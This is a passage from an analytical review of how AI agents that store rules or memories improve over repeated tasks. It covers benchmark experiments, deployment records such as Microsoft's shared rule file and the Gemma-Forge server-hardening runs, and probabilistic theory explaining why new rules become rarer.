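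A smaller experiment on 14 tasks tested nearly the reverse. GPT-5.5 restarted with an empty context window after at most two hours, but kept its files and a progress note that included the judge's feedback. It scored 43.4, compared with 42.6 in one continuous session. GPT-5.4 scored 27.6 with restarts and 26.1 without. Restarts helped on some tasks and hurt on others, so these small gains may be due to chance. But restarting apparently did no overall harm as long as the files and written notes were kept.

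The size of the context window had a clearer effect. On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored higher with a window of a million tokens (units of text, each about a word or part of one) than with 200,000. The advantage was 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve. The larger window raised scores throughout the run, but progress still slowed. If agents slowed down mainly because earlier attempts no longer fitted into the window, the advantage should have grown over time, but it shrank slightly.

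### Faster progress in newer models

Returns can diminish within every run while each new model gets further in the same time. *EdgeBench* measured this on 18 tasks, chosen because the models' first attempts at them were about equally good, averaging 6.9 points. It defined learning speed as the number of points a model gained in two hours. Learning speed rose about eightfold in 221 days, from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

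That is one doubling every 74 days. A trend line through the two best models at each release date gives a slower rate, about one doubling every three months. A larger share of the newer models' submissions improved on the best score so far, so their gains did not come only from submitting more often.

Learning speed in this sense combines how quickly a model approaches its ceiling with how high that ceiling is. The scores on all 134 tasks suggest that the ceiling's height matters a great deal. After two hours, four of the five models had reached 75% or 76% of their twelve-hour scores, which ranged from 31.0 to 51.3. The stronger models followed a higher curve of nearly the same shape. Models with equal first attempts may still differ in prior knowledge, since a stronger model may know better how to repair an equally poor draft. The trend cannot continue for long on this scale, because a model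 that starts at 7 points can gain at most 93.

More recent models have begun to learn from practice, which earlier ones hardly did. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models play the board game Earthborne Rangers ten times. Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially from game to game. A flat curve in an older model can therefore mean that it never learned much, rather than that its returns diminished.

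### Repeated passes over the same tasks

Agents that carry lessons from one task to another are closer to the agents with rule libraries. *Synergy* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests one such system. After each task, the agent stores a record of what the task required and a short script of how it proceeded. On a later task, the system retrieves records of similar tasks and adds them to the prompt, favouring those that have proved useful. A record's value rises or falls with how well the agent performs when using it.

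They ran the agent repeatedly through SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and OpenRCA, in which an agent looks for the cause of failures in computer systems. The last column below gives the share of the gain that would have come by the fifth epoch if the score had risen by the same amount each time:

| Tasks and model | Epochs | First score | Best score | Gain by epoch 5 | With steady growth |
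|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.5 | 15 | 63.0% | 82.6% | 71% | 29% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Nex 1.1 | 12 | 60.8% | 83.0% | 72% | 36% |
| OpenRCA, Qwen 3.5 | 8 | 11.9% | 29.6% | 73% | 57% |

Nie and colleagues point out that more than 70% of the improvement came by the fifth epoch in all three runs. This is much stronger evidence of a slowdown for Qwen 3.5 on SWE-bench Verified than for the OpenRCA run. On SWE-bench Verified, the score rose by about 3.5 points per epoch up to the fifth and by about 0.6 afterwards. On OpenRCA, the gain per epoch only fell by half, from 3.2 points to 1.6. All three curves slowed but kept rising.

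Every epoch uses the same tasks, so from the second epoch on, the agent has already seen every test case. When it faces a software problem again, the most similar record in its store is likely to be its own earlier attempt. An agent that only repeated its past successes and retried the rest, relying on chance, would produce a similar curve. It would soon solve the problems on which one attempt in three succeeds, then take longer and longer to solve the harder ones. The growth experiment has no comparison like the restarts in *EdgeBench* to rule this out.

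The gain on new tasks could be much smaller, as it was in FLEX. Nie and colleagues gave stored experience to a new agent on a third benchmark, OneMillion, and the agent's pass rate rose from 3.8% to 23.5%. This shows that a different agent can use the records, but they came from earlier runs on the same benchmark, probably including the tasks the new agent faced.

*Darwinian Memory* (2026) tracked, over five rounds, agents that operate apps through their graphical interfaces. Success rates trended upward with the memory system and stagnated without it. Because the success rate was measured separately for each round, the results show dips that a best-so-far score would have hidden, for Qwen3-VL in the third round and for Seed-1.6 in the second. The paper attributes these dips to the system suppressing plans that had proved risky, which forced the agents to explore again. Given these dips,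 five rounds don't establish a plateau or a regular slowdown.

### Tests on new tasks

In *RPMS*, Yuan, Yuan and Xie (2026) had an agent running on the small model Llama 3.1 8B practise household chores in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. A typical chore is to find an apple, heat it in the microwave and put it in the fridge. The agent went through 140 practice tasks three times and stored successful action sequences, corrections of failed ones and confirmed facts about what each action requires. After each pass, the researchers froze this memory and tested the agent once on each of 134 other tasks.

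| Rounds of practice | Entries in memory | Tasks solved with memory | Tasks solved with memory and hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 48 (35.8%) | 68 (50.7%) |
| 1 | 233 | 52 (38.8%) | 71 (53.0%) |
| 2 | 331 | 56 (41.8%) | 73 (54.5%) |
| 3 | 449 | 57 (42.5%) | 75 (56.0%) |

Yuan and colleagues describe the gains from memory as saturating. The first two rounds added four solved tasks each and the third added one, which is too little evidence to establish a plateau. With the memory from the first round, they report 55 solved tasks in their main experiment but 52 in the learning curve, a difference about as large as the steps in the curve. With the hand-written rules, the gains barely slowed, at three, two and two tasks. The second round added the most solved tasks per new entry, with four for 98 entries.

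With the hand-written rules alone, the model solved 20 more tasks than it did without help, while three rounds of practice added nine. So the small model, like the one in EMR, was capable of using much better advice than it had gathered for itself. At the other extreme, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the full system solved all but two of the test tasks (98.5%). A curve for that model would level off simply because almost no tasks are left to solve.

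In *OpenHospital* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), 38 doctor agents in 19 departments treated simulated patients in 22 training batches of about 500. After each patient, the agents compared their examinations, diagnosis and treatment with the correct ones and stored their conclusions. Between the first batch and the last, the share of ordered examinations that were appropriate rose from 45.1% to 61.3%, diagnostic accuracy from 48.1% to 57.3%, and the score for treatment plans from 58.5% to 61.5%. The agents also read about 8% less text per batch, which made them cheaper to run.

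Liu and colleagues report upward trends in all three measures across the batches, with no plateau. This is compatible with the slowdown in Agent Hospital. The 10,800 training patients in *OpenHospital* amount to fewer than 600 per department, whereas the steep rise in Agent Hospital lasted for at least 2,000 patients. The *OpenHospital* cases are also more varied, covering 583 diseases and 467 combinations of two diseases. If they were spread evenly, the agents would see about ten patients per condition, compared with more than 1,200 in Agent Hospital. The *OpenHospital* agents were probably still meeting many conditions for the first or second time when the experiment ended.

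The published scores come from the training batches, although Liu and colleagues had set aside a tenth of the patients for testing. Training scores are still a fair test if every patient is new, because the agents treat each one before they learn the right answer. But the paper's example of progress is a patient whom the same doctor agent misdiagnoses in batch 1 and diagnoses correctly in batch 22. At least one patient therefore appeared twice, and the scores would be too high if many patients were repeated.

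How soon a curve levels off seems to depend strongly on how repetitive the tasks are. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) tested one method on six benchmarks and found curves of several shapes. The method predicts an agent's next steps so that the computer can prepare them in advance, and it uses a memory of earlier tasks to improve the predictions. In ALFWorld, which has only six types of chore, accuracy quickly climbed to about 40% and stayed there, compared with 16% without memory. On a set of planning problems, accuracy was still rising in the second half of the tasks, from about 24% to 34%. On two other kinds of benchmark, memory mostly gave a steady advantage, though the advantage grew on the question-answering set HotpotQA.

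Accuracy on ALFWorld did plateau. The reported figure is an average over all tasks so far, so it could level off only if accuracy on the newest tasks had also stopped rising. On the planning problems, the same averaging means that accuracy on the latest tasks was above 34% and was rising faster than the curve suggests. However, both results measure how well an agent's steps were predicted, and better predictions make an agent faster but not more successful.

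## Records from agents in real use

In most of the experiments so far, every case came with a correct answer or a score. An agent in daily use gets feedback only when somebody notices a mistake, and people usually decide which lessons to keep. The work also changes, because engineers rewrite the software and switch to newer base models.

### Review comments as rules at Microsoft

*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty, 2026) describes how a team at Microsoft kept the rules for its coding agents in one shared text file. An agent reads the file at the start of each session and checks its code against a list before submitting it. A human reviewer then comments on the code. If the engineer accepts a comment and thinks the mistake could plausibly recur elsewhere, they add a rule to the file.

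In one case, the agent shut down a network client that the software framework manages itself. A reviewer objected, and a rule against doing so was added to the file. Nobody retests the agent on the original task, so the rules are accepted without validation. Only seven of the 18 rules came from human reviewers. Four came from automated review tools, three from errors in running services, and the other four apparently from the agents' own analysis.

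| Week | Sessions so far | Rules in the file | New rules per session that week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | – |
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 6 | 16 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 9 | 18 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 11 | 18 | 0 |

Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty call this growth logarithmic and explain that the rules came to cover the most common patterns. The best-fitting logarithmic curve comes within about one rule of each of the last four points. But a logarithmic curve slows from the start, whereas the yield per session rose in the second week. It is also undefined at session zero. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 18.5 rules comes within one rule of all five points. The two curves differ mainly in their predictions for the next 11 sessions, when the logarithmic curve would add four or five rules and the logistic curve almost none.

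Five data points are too few to establish the shape of the curve, but the slowdown is probably not just chance. Only 2 of the 13 added rules came from the last five sessions. If each rule had been equally likely to come from any session, the last five would have produced so few only about one time in 40. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the comparison splits the sessions where the drop is largest. The file's separate list of coding standards also grew more slowly each week, at 1.7, 1.3 and then 1.0 additions per session.

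It is unclear from the record why the growth slowed. Sessions in which the agents wrote code produced more than two rules each, while the one session of repository maintenance produced a single rule, so the last weeks may have brought less instructive work. Engineers also decide what deserves a new rule. When the network-client rule contradicted an older rule about closing resources, the team narrowed the older rule, which improved the agents' instructions without changing the count. Without a control group, nobody can tell how much the rules reduced the number of mistakes left to learn from.

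### Mistakes that returned and mistakes that did not

Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty tracked nine types of mistake and saw none of them again after adding a rule. They count 74 "session-exposures" without a recurrence, adding up the sessions that followed each rule. A rule from the first session contributes ten, and a rule from the fifth contributes six. In many of these sessions, the agent may have had no opportunity to repeat the mistake. For example, an agent that spends a session investigating an outage may never create a network client.

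A formula from Zhang (2026), in *From Software Factory to Solution Factory*, helps to judge such a zero. Suppose a mistake would occur on average λ times per session without a rule, and the rule prevents a share d of these mistakes. The probability of seeing no recurrence in T sessions is then

**P(none) = e^(−(1 − d)λT)**

Suppose the Microsoft rules had no effect (d = 0). If each mistake normally occurred in one session out of ten, we would expect an average of 7.4 recurrences in the 74 exposures, and the probability of seeing none would be below 0.1%. If each occurred in one session out of a hundred, that probability would be 48%. The absence of recurrences is therefore strong evidence for the rules only if the mistakes were common, and the team did not measure how common they were beforehand.

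Other records contain many repeated mistakes. Zhang's own agents wrote 104 rules in 20 days, and 5 of the mistakes behind them were recorded as happening again in the same project. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) covers 118 agent failures in a personal repository of documents and scripts, mostly over six weeks. After a fix, 39 were followed by another failure of the same kind, 8 had no such failure for at least a week, and the outcome of the other 71 is unknown. The categories are broad, which makes recurrences more likely. "Stale documentation" alone accounts for 48 failures. But *Memory Isn't Learning* (Meiklejohn, 2026) includes a developer's account of one specific bug that happened five times while the agent's notes about its failures accumulated.

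### Longer records of rule growth

Zhang's record covers several software projects that share a template and copy rules from one another. Dividing the new rules in each project by its completed tasks gives a rough yield per case:

| Project, in order of creation | Completed tasks | New rules | New rules per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| stock_game | 60 | 33 | 0.55 |
| new_game | 21 | 12 | 0.57 |
| quant_home | 25 | 36 | 1.44 |
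| paper_agent | 15 | 17 | 1.13 |
| learning_agent | 6 | 1 | 0.17 |

The yield did not fall steadily as the shared stock of rules grew. It more than doubled in the third project and stayed high in the fourth, a system for writing research papers, apparently because new kinds of work brought new mistakes. The last project started with many copied rules and had a very low yield, but it covered only six tasks in three days, too few to show that the copied rules were the reason. The need for human attention did not fall either. A person has to approve changes to the agents' scripts, and proposals for such changes rose from 0.40 per task in the first project to 1.50 in the last.

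Hassanzadeh Aliabadi found that his agents' rule text grew from 4,921 to 17,366 words in the first 18 days, or about 690 words a day. After he cut it to 11,877 words, it grew much more slowly, by about 155 words a day over the next three weeks. However, word counts also depend on how concisely he wrote.

His agents kept making new mistakes. Each time he added an automatic check for one form of stale documentation, another form appeared within nine days, because the repository was still changing. Two audits on a single day near the end turned up 35 of the 118 failures, so the number of known failures depended heavily on how hard he looked.

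The largest record shows no slowdown in the growth of instruction files. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) followed 247,694 instructions for coding agents in 1,867 public software repositories. The average instruction file more than tripled in length over its lifetime. Excluding mass rewrites, which removed at least three quarters of a file at once, it gained 4.7 instructions per commit (a saved set of changes). Mass rewrites accounted for about two thirds of the instructions that disappeared. In 52 files that Chakrabarti followed through a rewrite, growth was faster afterward, at 4.8% per commit compared with 2.8% before.

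Chakrabarti argues that this happens because people forget why they added an instruction and are then afraid to delete it. People were less likely to remove older instructions. In a controlled experiment, agents that maintained a set of instructions ended up with about three times as many as they needed. When they could add comments explaining why each instruction was there, the excess almost disappeared.

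This is good evidence that libraries in real use do not level off by themselves, but weaker evidence about learning. Many of the instructions are build commands or coding conventions that no mistake prompted and nobody had to test. The commits also seem to be only those that changed the instruction file. People edit the file when they have something to add, so growth per edit can stay constant even if edits become rarer.

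### Rules that move into permanent code

A library can also stop growing because an organisation moves rules out of it. *Agent Gym* (Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Google Cloud that corrects an invoice-processing agent's output. An expert points out an error, and a language model drafts a rule with exact conditions. The system checks the rule against a sample of other invoices, and the expert approves it. If a rule later fires so often that it reveals a systematic fault in the agent, engineers should build the correction into the agent's permanent logic and retire the rule.

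The online shop could do the same by programming its return form to reject opened headphones. It would then remove the headphone rule from the library, but would handle these requests at least as reliably as before.

Agent Gym does not yet automate this step, and Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues give no deployment data. But other teams already turn lessons into code. *Trace2Policy* (2026) describes a system that checks waybills, the documents that accompany shipments. A human curator refined its learned rules every day for 22 days in production, and the rules ended up as 1,193 lines of Python. The system could still fall back on the language model but never did. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi fixed 38 of his 118 failures with code or configuration changes, 57 by correcting a document, and only 23 by writing or editing a rule, so a count of written rules would leave out about four fifths of these fixes.

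Some products also retire rules automatically. Cursor's code-review agent proposes rules based on developers' reactions, activates those that gather enough support and disables those that stop being useful, according to the company's *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support*.

### Four runs of Gemma-Forge

Gemma-Forge has a more direct measure of performance. Rollins presents it in *Architecture Brief* as a personal project, separate from his work as an AI strategist at Dell. An agent running on the open model Gemma 4 configures a Linux server to meet about 270 requirements of a US military security standard. It either meets each requirement or escalates it after several failed attempts. It saves lessons as it works and attempts the same requirements in the next run.

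| Run | Share fixed | Fixed now but not in the run before | Fixed in the run before but not now | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | – | – | 4.97 million |
| 2 | 58% | 59 | 1 | 5.14 million |
| 3 | 60% | 14 | 10 | 6.49 million |
| 4 | 56% | 8 | 17 | – |

Rollins writes in *Run 3* that the learning curve was flattening. By then the agent had stored more than 1,500 lessons. It used 26% more tokens than in the second run but fixed only five more requirements. He suspects that because of lessons about earlier states of the server, the agent was pursuing problems that no longer existed.

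The journal also gives "rules per hour", which was 20.0, 20.8 and 16.7 in the first three runs. The "rules" are the security requirements, and multiplying the rate by the length of the run gives about 270 each time. The rate fell in the third run because the agent took 16.2 hours instead of 13 to work through the same list, so the drop isn't evidence of slower learning.

Rollins changed the system between runs, so the three fix rates don't measure learning alone. In the first run, as Rollins notes in *The Journey*, the memory stored everything but the agent learned nothing from it. He repaired the memory before the second run, so the 23-point jump mostly reflects having a working memory at all. He attributes the small gain in the third run mainly to instructions he had improved by hand. Chance could also explain that gain. If each of the 24 requirements whose outcome changed had been equally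 likely to improve or worsen, 14 or more would have improved 27% of the time.

In the fourth run, Rollins changed only how lessons were selected, adding a routine that ranked them by how often the agent succeeded in the category they came from (*Run 4*). Because most audit requirements had failed, the routine also lowered the rank of a proven lesson about audit settings, and notes on fresh failures replaced it in the prompt. The agent then gave up after six attempts on a requirement that it had fixed at the first attempt in the third run. Seventeen or more losses out of 25 changes would happen by chance about 5% of the time, but the log for this requirement makes it likely that the lessons caused some of the losses.

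### Rarer, harder or unnoticed problems

The remaining failures in Gemma-Forge involve harder requirements, not rarer ones, since every requirement comes up once per run. In the third run, Rollins found that the agent fixed all the service settings and 96% of the authentication requirements, but only 33% of the audit requirements and none of those about login banners. Some of the audit failures occurred because the agent made changes in the wrong order. One requirement locks the audit settings, so it has to come last. Rollins wrote this into the agent's instructions, and the agent mostly complied, but three audit requirements still failed because it reached them after the lock. He concluded that the program around the model should enforce the order.

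At Microsoft, the remaining problems also look harder to write as rules. Of 36 review comments, 19 concerned architecture or the design of interfaces between programs, and only 5 concerned mechanical errors or style. Design questions come up in most projects, but the right answer depends on the project. Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty interpret these numbers as a shift towards design, but they have no breakdown from before the rules, so reviewers may always have commented mostly on design.

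The team's later rules may also have addressed rarer problems. After the first week, the number of general rules stayed at 4 while the number of specific ones, which usually apply to fewer cases, rose from 6 to 14. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) offers better evidence that many problems occur only once. In this experiment, an agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2 drew 290 lessons from 147 task records. Merging similar lessons left 191 guidelines, 144 of which rested on a single lesson. Some may be duplicates in different words, but most of what the agent learned had apparently come up only once.

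Rule-writing can also slow because mistakes go unnoticed. In *Admitted Is Not Effective*, Gullstrand Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält (2026) ran a team of agents 880 times on real issues from two Python projects. One agent reviewed each code change, another used the review comments to propose rules after every ten changes, and a third decided which rules to admit. The reviewer averaged only 0.45 comments per change and made none on 58% of the changes that later failed hidden tests, so the agents had little to learn from despite many failures.

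They still admitted 55 of 89 proposed rules, but the rules did not measurably help on new issues. The agents succeeded in 62 of 240 attempts with the original rules and 56 with the learned ones, a difference well within chance. The hidden tests exposed failures that the reviewer had missed. A team without such tests would have seen only that its agents were proposing few rules, and could easily have concluded that little was left to learn.

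## Theory: why new rules become rarer

An agent can gain fewer new rules over time without getting worse at learning, because common types of case turn up early and most later cases repeat them. Novikov derives whole learning curves from this effect, without assuming that later cases are harder or that the learner slows down.

### The chance that the next case is new

Suppose that every case belongs to a type, and that type k makes up a share p_k of all cases. Each case is drawn independently of earlier ones. In the simplest version of Novikov's model, the agent learns a working rule for a type from the first case it sees of that type, and never loses the rule.

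After n cases, the agent still lacks a rule for type k only if all n cases belonged to other types. The probability of this is (1 − p_k)^n. The next case belongs to type k with probability p_k. Multiplying the two and adding up over all types gives the probability that the agent has no rule for the next case:

**x(n) = Σ p_k (1 − p_k)^n**

This uncovered share, x(n), is one minus the coverage. It is also the expected yield of the next case, because the agent gains one rule only if the case's type is new. The same result follows from counting types. After n cases the agent has met T(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − p_k)^n] types on average, and T(n + 1) − T(n) = x(n). Every term of x(n) shrinks as n grows, so in this model the expected yield can only fall.

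In the accounting identity for agents that learn from failures, x(n) is the failure rate, and the other three shares each equal 1. For an agent that writes a lesson after every case, successful or not, x(n) is the share of lessons that are not duplicates. Types that the base model handles without help need no rule, so for an agent that learns from failures, the sum includes only the types that the model gets wrong.

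### How the mix of cases shapes the curve

If there are K equally common types, the uncovered share is (1 − 1/K)^n, or very nearly e^(−n/K), so it falls exponentially. Suppose the online shop receives 200 equally common types of return request. Its agent meets about 127 of them in the first 200 requests and about 196 in the first 800, which leaves only about four to learn.

In a heavy-tailed mix, p_k is proportional to 1/k^(1+α), where k is the type's rank by frequency and α is a positive number. After n cases, the agent has probably met the types that make up more than about 1/n of all cases and missed the much rarer ones. The rank at which p_k drops to 1/n grows as n^(1/(1+α)), and so does the number of types met:

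**T(n) ∝ n^(1/(1+α))**

The yield is the rate at which this number grows, so it falls as a power law:

**x(n) ∝ n^(−α/(1+α))**

Novikov gets the same exponent, along with the constants, by replacing the sum with an integral. If α is 1, so that p_k is proportional to 1/k², the most common type makes up 61% of the shop's requests, the next 15% and the third 7%. After n requests, the agent has met about 1.38·√n types, and the chance that the next request is of a new type is about 0.69/√n. This gives about 14 types after 100 requests (the exact sum gives 13) and 138 after 10,000, while the chance of a new type falls from about 7% to 0.7%. The number of types keeps growing without limit, but a tenfold increase takes a hundred times as many requests.

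In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) also considers a mix in which frequencies fall by a constant factor from one type to the next. The uncovered share then shrinks roughly as 1/n. The sum of 1/n over many cases grows logarithmically, and so does the library. If each type is half as common as the one before, every doubling of the number of cases adds one type.

This table compares the three mixes. Each cell gives the number of types met and the chance that the next case is new:

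| Cases so far | 200 equally common types | Frequency proportional to 1/k² | Each type half as common as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79 (61%) | 13 (6.9%) | 7 (1.4%) |
| 200 | 127 (37%) | 19 (4.9%) | 8 (0.7%) |
| 800 | 196 (1.8%) | 39 (2.4%) | 10 (0.2%) |
| 10,000 | 200 (0%) | 138 (0.7%) | 14 (0.01%) |

The same learner thus produces an exponential, a power-law or a logarithmic curve, depending only on the cases it receives. Novikov concludes that the shape of a learning curve reflects the environment more than the learner. Some of the evidence on agents fits this view. Prediction accuracy levelled off quickly on ALFWorld, which has only six types of chore. In Zhang's software projects, the number of new rules per task rose when the agents took on new kinds of work.

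The simulated hospital does not fit the simplest model. By the formula, a doctor agent in the hospital's first version would have met nearly all of the 24 combinations of disease and severity after 100 patients, yet it was still making mistakes it could learn from after thousands. Either the types that matter are much finer than disease and severity, or one encounter with a type is not enough to learn its rule.

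### The value of late rules

Types that the agent meets late also matter less. In the 1/k² example, a type that first appears around the 100th request makes up, on average, 0.5% of all requests. One that first appears around the 10,000th makes up 0.005%, so its rule will help about once in 20,000 requests. Between the 100th and 10,000th requests, the yield falls by a factor of 10, but the coverage gained per request falls by a factor of 1,000. The library grows from 13 rules to 138 while coverage rises only from 93% to 99.3%, so with this mix of cases, performance levels off long before the size of the library does.

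Chance makes late progress hard to judge. Hutter points out that a single run has no proper curve for the chance of a new item, because each item is either new or not. The running total of new items is much smoother. In the 1/k² example, the agent should meet about seven new types between its 10,000th and 11,000th requests, but four or ten would not be unusual. A short stretch without new rules is therefore weak evidence that none are left.

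This all assumes that the agent takes cases as they come. An agent that can choose what to practise may do better, as Novikov shows for a learner whose later work consists of four situations that make up 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of cases. After five practice cases drawn in those proportions, the learner can handle 82.9% of its later work on average, compared with 76.3% if it practises all four situations equally often. After 20 practice cases, equal practice is better, at 99.7% compared with 97.6%. A short training run should therefore concentrate on common situations, and a long one should give rare situations more than their natural share. But this requires knowing in advance which situations exist, and a deployed agent usually discovers them only when something goes wrong.

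### The same result for vocabularies and neural networks

Linguists describe the growth in the number of types with Heaps' law. The number of different words in a text grows as a power of its length, with an exponent below 1, because later pages mostly reuse earlier words. Heaps' law is closely related to Zipf's law, under which the frequency of the k-th most common word falls roughly as a power of k. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, derives Heaps' law from Zipf's law under broad conditions. If the Zipf exponent is 1 + α, the vocabulary grows with exponent 1/(1+α), as does the number of types an agent meets.

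Real texts follow this relation only loosely. Dębowski notes that simple estimates for novel-length texts often give a Zipf exponent of about 1. Vocabulary would then grow almost in proportion to text length under the formula, but the measured growth exponent is about 0.8. Words also come in bursts, so a name that has just appeared is likely to appear again soon. Rough estimates of how common each type is would probably predict the growth of a rule library no more accurately.

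Hutter wanted to explain why the errors of neural networks fall as a power of the amount of training data. His model learner stores every labelled item it sees and makes a mistake only when the next item is new, so its expected error is exactly x(n). Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning. It arguably describes an agent with a rule library better, because such an agent stores what it learned and looks it up later.

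He also applied the formula to word frequencies in the first 20,469 words of a book. More than half of the different words occurred only once. A power law fitted the learning curve reasonably well at first, but later the error fell faster than it predicted. A finite list of words has a rarest word, and once a learner has only the rarest words left to meet, the error shrinks exponentially. The same should happen to an agent that draws its cases from a fixed benchmark, even if the work that the benchmark represents never runs out of new, rare problems.

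In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues derive the same exponents in a slightly different way. They assume that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, which they call quanta, and that the frequencies with which the network needs them follow a power law. The network learns a skill only when its training data contain at least τ examples of it. The number of skills learned then grows as (n/τ)^(1/(1+α)), and the part of the error that training can remove falls as n^(−α/(1+α)). A higher threshold delays learning without changing the exponent. If α is 1, quadrupling τ halves the number of skills learned from the same data.

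The model was tested by training small networks on 500 types of logic puzzle, whose frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. The networks learned the puzzle types roughly in order of frequency. They learned each type rather suddenly, but their average error fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can produce a smooth power law from many sudden steps, although the puzzles were built to satisfy the model's assumptions.

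In real language models, however, the prediction of most words improved at several model sizes rather than at one, so most predictions probably depend on several skills. Many of an agent's cases may likewise need several rules at once. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model accurately predicts how error falls with model size, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with the number of training steps.

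*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the argument to repeated training on the same text and notes that further passes create no new rare skills. An agent that learns each type the first time it sees it would add no rules in a second epoch. FLEX added 903 entries after its first epoch, so either many lessons took more than one pass to learn or the later entries were not really new types.

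Heavy tails also occur outside language. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) counted the board positions in games played by AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself. In Connect Four and Pentago, the frequency of a position fell as a power of its rank.

### Estimating how much is left to find

An agent's developers rarely know the frequencies p_k, but they can estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new type without them. The Good–Turing method, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while working on German ciphers during the Second World War, divides the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of observations.

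The formula for x(n) shows why this works. The probability that type k has occurred exactly once in n cases is n·p_k·(1 − p_k)^(n−1). Summing this over all types and dividing by n gives Σ p_k (1 − p_k)^(n−1), which is x(n − 1). The estimate therefore equals, on average, the uncovered share just before the latest case. If many types have occurred only once, many others have probably not occurred at all.

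In the experiment that merged 290 lessons into 191 guidelines, 144 of the guidelines were each based on a single lesson. The estimated chance that the next lesson would be new was therefore 144/290, or about one half. The agent apparently still had much to learn from these tasks.

The same numbers give a rough forecast. In a heavy-tailed mix, a share 1/(1+α) of the types met so far have occurred only once. Here that share is 144/191, or 75%, which implies that α is about one third and that the number of guidelines grows as n^0.75. Another 290 lessons would then add about 130 guidelines, compared with 191 from the first 290. This forecast is less secure than the estimate for the next lesson because the share may change. Dębowski notes that in real texts the proportion of words that occur only once changes as the text gets longer.

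Imperfect merging can also distort the estimate considerably. If 36 of the 144 single-lesson guidelines repeat 36 of the others in different words, merging each pair would leave 72 single-lesson guidelines and lower the estimated chance of a new lesson from 50% to 25%.

Both the formula for x(n) and the Good–Turing estimate also assume that the observations are independent draws from a mix that does not change. The 290 lessons are not fully independent, since each task record supplied about two of them on average. In daily use, cases often come in clusters. If the shop sells a faulty batch of headphones, its agent may see fifty similar returns in a week and write almost no new rules. Its developers could easily conclude that little is left to learn, but if the shop then starts selling bicycles, the mix of cases will change and the agent will probably need new rules.

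### Imperfect learning and forgetting

Novikov relaxes the assumption that one encounter is enough to master a type of case. Each time a case comes up, the learner masters its type with probability w if it hasn't already, or loses mastery with probability u if it has. An agent could lose mastery of a type by replacing a good rule with a worse one.

Without forgetting, a lower w slows the agent down, but the agent still learns every type eventually. If the shop's agent learns from half of its encounters with unmastered types, it needs about 400 requests instead of 200 to learn 127 of the 200 equally common types.

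Forgetting creates a ceiling. Let q be the probability that the learner has mastered a given type. At each encounter it gains mastery with probability w(1 − q) and loses it with probability uq. The two balance when

**q = w / (w + u)**

With w = 0.6 and u = 0.1, coverage levels off at 86%, however many cases the agent handles. At that point the agent still writes about one good rule for every 12 cases, but each only replaces one it has lost. An agent can therefore keep producing validated rules at a steady rate while its performance stays flat.

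In this version of the model, common and rare types all reach the same ceiling, because the agent can forget a type only when it comes up. But a library with a size limit may delete a rule while the agent handles other cases. Suppose the agent learns every type at first sight but loses each rule with a probability of one in a thousand per case. It will then have a working rule about 91% of the time for a type that makes up 1% of cases, but only about 9% of the time for a type that makes up 0.01%. The agent usually loses the rule for the rarer type before that type comes up again.

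*DeepEdu-F* (2026), which describes an agent framework for education in Vietnam, provides some evidence that an agent often needs more than one encounter with a type of mistake to learn to avoid it. The agent adapted as it worked through 500 tasks, and it failed 142 times. Of these failures, 115 resembled at least one later failure, and 73 resembled at least five. Two failures counted as similar if a language model's numerical representations of their descriptions were close enough. That is a loose standard, and two mistakes with similar descriptions may need different rules. But so many similar failures would be surprising if the agent had learned to avoid each type of mistake after seeing it once.

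### Progress that builds on itself

Novikov's basic model treats every type separately, so learning one doesn't help with the others. *EdgeBench* instead assumes that solved parts of a task help the agent solve the rest, and uses this to explain its log-sigmoid curve. For example, getting a program to run makes it possible to find the remaining bugs, and proving a lemma makes the next step of a proof easier.

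The derivation divides a task into many small parts, each worth some of the attainable score. Let y be the share of this score that the agent has already earned. Each solved part helps with certain unsolved ones, and the chance that the agent solves a given part next is proportional to the help that this part receives. Expected progress is therefore proportional to the total help that solved parts give to unsolved ones. If help is spread evenly enough, this total is proportional to the solved share times the unsolved share:

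**dy/du = βy(1 − y)**

Here u measures how far the agent has advanced through increasing levels of difficulty, and β is the speed of progress. Gains are small at first because the agent has solved little that it can build on, and they become small again once little remains to be solved.

The next step connects difficulty to time. *EdgeBench* assumes that each level requires the agent to search through a constant multiple of what the previous level required, and that the agent searches at a constant rate. If the multiple is two, successive levels might take one, two, four and eight hours. The level that the agent has reached then grows with the logarithm of time, so log t can take the place of u:

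**dy/d(log t) = βy(1 − y)**

The solution is easiest to read as a ratio of solved to unsolved score:

**y / (1 − y) = (t / tmid)^β**

Here tmid is the time at which the agent has earned half the attainable score. Solving for y gives the curve the researchers fitted, y = 1 / (1 + (tmid/t)^β). If β is 1, the ratio doubles whenever the elapsed time doubles.

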